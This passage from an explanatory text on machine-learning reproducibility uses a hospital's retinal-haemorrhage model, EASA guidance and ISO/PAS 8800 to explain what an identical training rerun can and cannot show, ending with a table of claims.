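Here $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that this type of model can label in every possible way. With $d$ and $n$ both at 100,000 and $\delta$ at 5%, the limit is 83 percentage points, which is too large to be useful. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 355 million photographs. EASA says such limits are often too loose for neural networks unless the amount of data is unreasonably large. Even a tight limit would apply only to inputs from the same source as the training data. The agency suggests using limits based on a large test set instead, which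 are practical, but each applies to only one set of weights.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers undesired behaviour caused by output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors in a vehicle's AI. If a car's model mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow because the training data didn't determine how to classify that case, the mistake is an output insufficiency, and an exact rerun of the training would reproduce it. A rerun can help engineers trace a systematic error that they already know about. It can't detect a hardware error in the car, because that happens after training.

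### Adding 200 photographs

Suppose the hospital finds that its model from seed 17 misses small haemorrhages in photographs from the new camera. Doctors label 200 photographs that show such haemorrhages, and the team adds them to its 10,000 training photographs. The team then retrains in deterministic mode with the same seed, software and GPU.

The new run starts from the same initial weights as the old one, but the fixed seed preserves little else. Shuffling 10,200 photographs with seed 17 gives a different order from shuffling 10,000, so even the first batch differs and the runs diverge at the first step. With 128 photographs per batch, each epoch now has 80 steps instead of 79, and the random flips and crops are applied to different photographs. The new model is effectively one trained with a different seed, on slightly different data. In Chang and colleagues' experiment on refusals, sharing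 only the initial weights did not make models more alike.

If the new model no longer misses the haemorrhages, the team can't conclude from that alone that the 200 photographs fixed the fault, even if it kept the seed fixed. If 40% of seeds would have given a model with this fault before the change, a new run had a 60% chance of avoiding it even if the photographs had no effect. To test their effect, the team could train models from ten seeds with the new photographs. If the photographs made no difference, the chance that all ten models would avoid the fault is about 0.6%.

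The new model may also have lost abilities that the old one had. Suppose the two models disagree on 300 of 10,000 held-out photographs from the old cameras, with a yes-or-no answer for each, and the new one is right on 160 and the old one on 140. The new model then gets 140 photographs wrong that the old one got right, which the team might miss because overall accuracy has gone up by 0.2 points. Any of those 140 could come from a patient in danger of blindness, so the old model's clean record on 3,000 test photographs doesn't carry over.

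The team can rerun most of its tests in minutes because the photographs are already labelled. Evidence from people using the model, such as a three-month trial with doctors, is harder to replace. The team must also remove the 200 photographs from any test set they came from, since EASA asks that test data share no examples with training data. EASA also warns that going back to correct or extend the data may invalidate the test set, so the team may need new photographs of haemorrhages to show that the fault is gone.

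The team could instead continue training from the old weights, using mostly the new photographs. The result would probably stay closer to the old model, but it would still be a different function that needs testing. When an applicant adapts an existing model to a new or related task in this way, EASA reapplies all its learning-process objectives (LM-01 to LM-15).

Aviation rules don't bind a hospital, but EASA's table of changes gives an idea of how much an assessor might re-examine. When a system approved at one airport moves to another, which resembles the hospital's change of camera, LM-04 to LM-15 apply again, including the tests of performance, stability and robustness. When the applicant moves to a newer version of the training framework, LM-01 to LM-15 apply, but it can reuse its earlier evidence on data collection and labelling.

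In the framework case, bitwise reproducibility could save work. If the hospital retrains on the old 10,000 photographs under the new version and gets exactly the same weights, the old test results still apply, provided the software that runs the model hasn't changed. EASA's table has no exception for this, but an applicant would have a good argument for one.

The team should do a similar rerun before it adds the 200 photographs. If the old configuration still produces the old weights, any change in the next run comes from the photographs and the reshuffling they cause, rather than from an unnoticed driver update. The rerun also confirms that the team can recreate the released model if investigators ask.

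### Which claims an identical rerun supports

The table lists claims that a team might want to make about its model.

| Claim | Does an identical rerun support it? | What else the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic runs the file that the team tested | Not needed | Matching hashes of the two files |
| The released weights came from the declared data, code and seed | Yes | A complete record of the configuration |
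| No undisclosed data influenced the weights | Yes, if it covers every step | Trust in the software that does the replay |
| No random hardware error altered the weights | Yes | Ideally, a rerun on a different chip |
| The training code has no mistakes | No | Code review and tests of each component |
| A software upgrade left the model unchanged | Yes, if the rerun uses the new version | A check of the software that runs the model |
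| The declared data contain no harmful bias or backdoor | No | A search of the data and tests of the model |
| The 200 new photographs cured the fault | No | Several seeds trained with and without them |
| A model from another seed would behave the same way | No | Stress tests of sibling models |
| The model works on the new camera | No | Labelled photographs from that camera |
| Test results for the old model apply to the retrained one | Only if the weights are identical | Otherwise, new tests of the retrained model |
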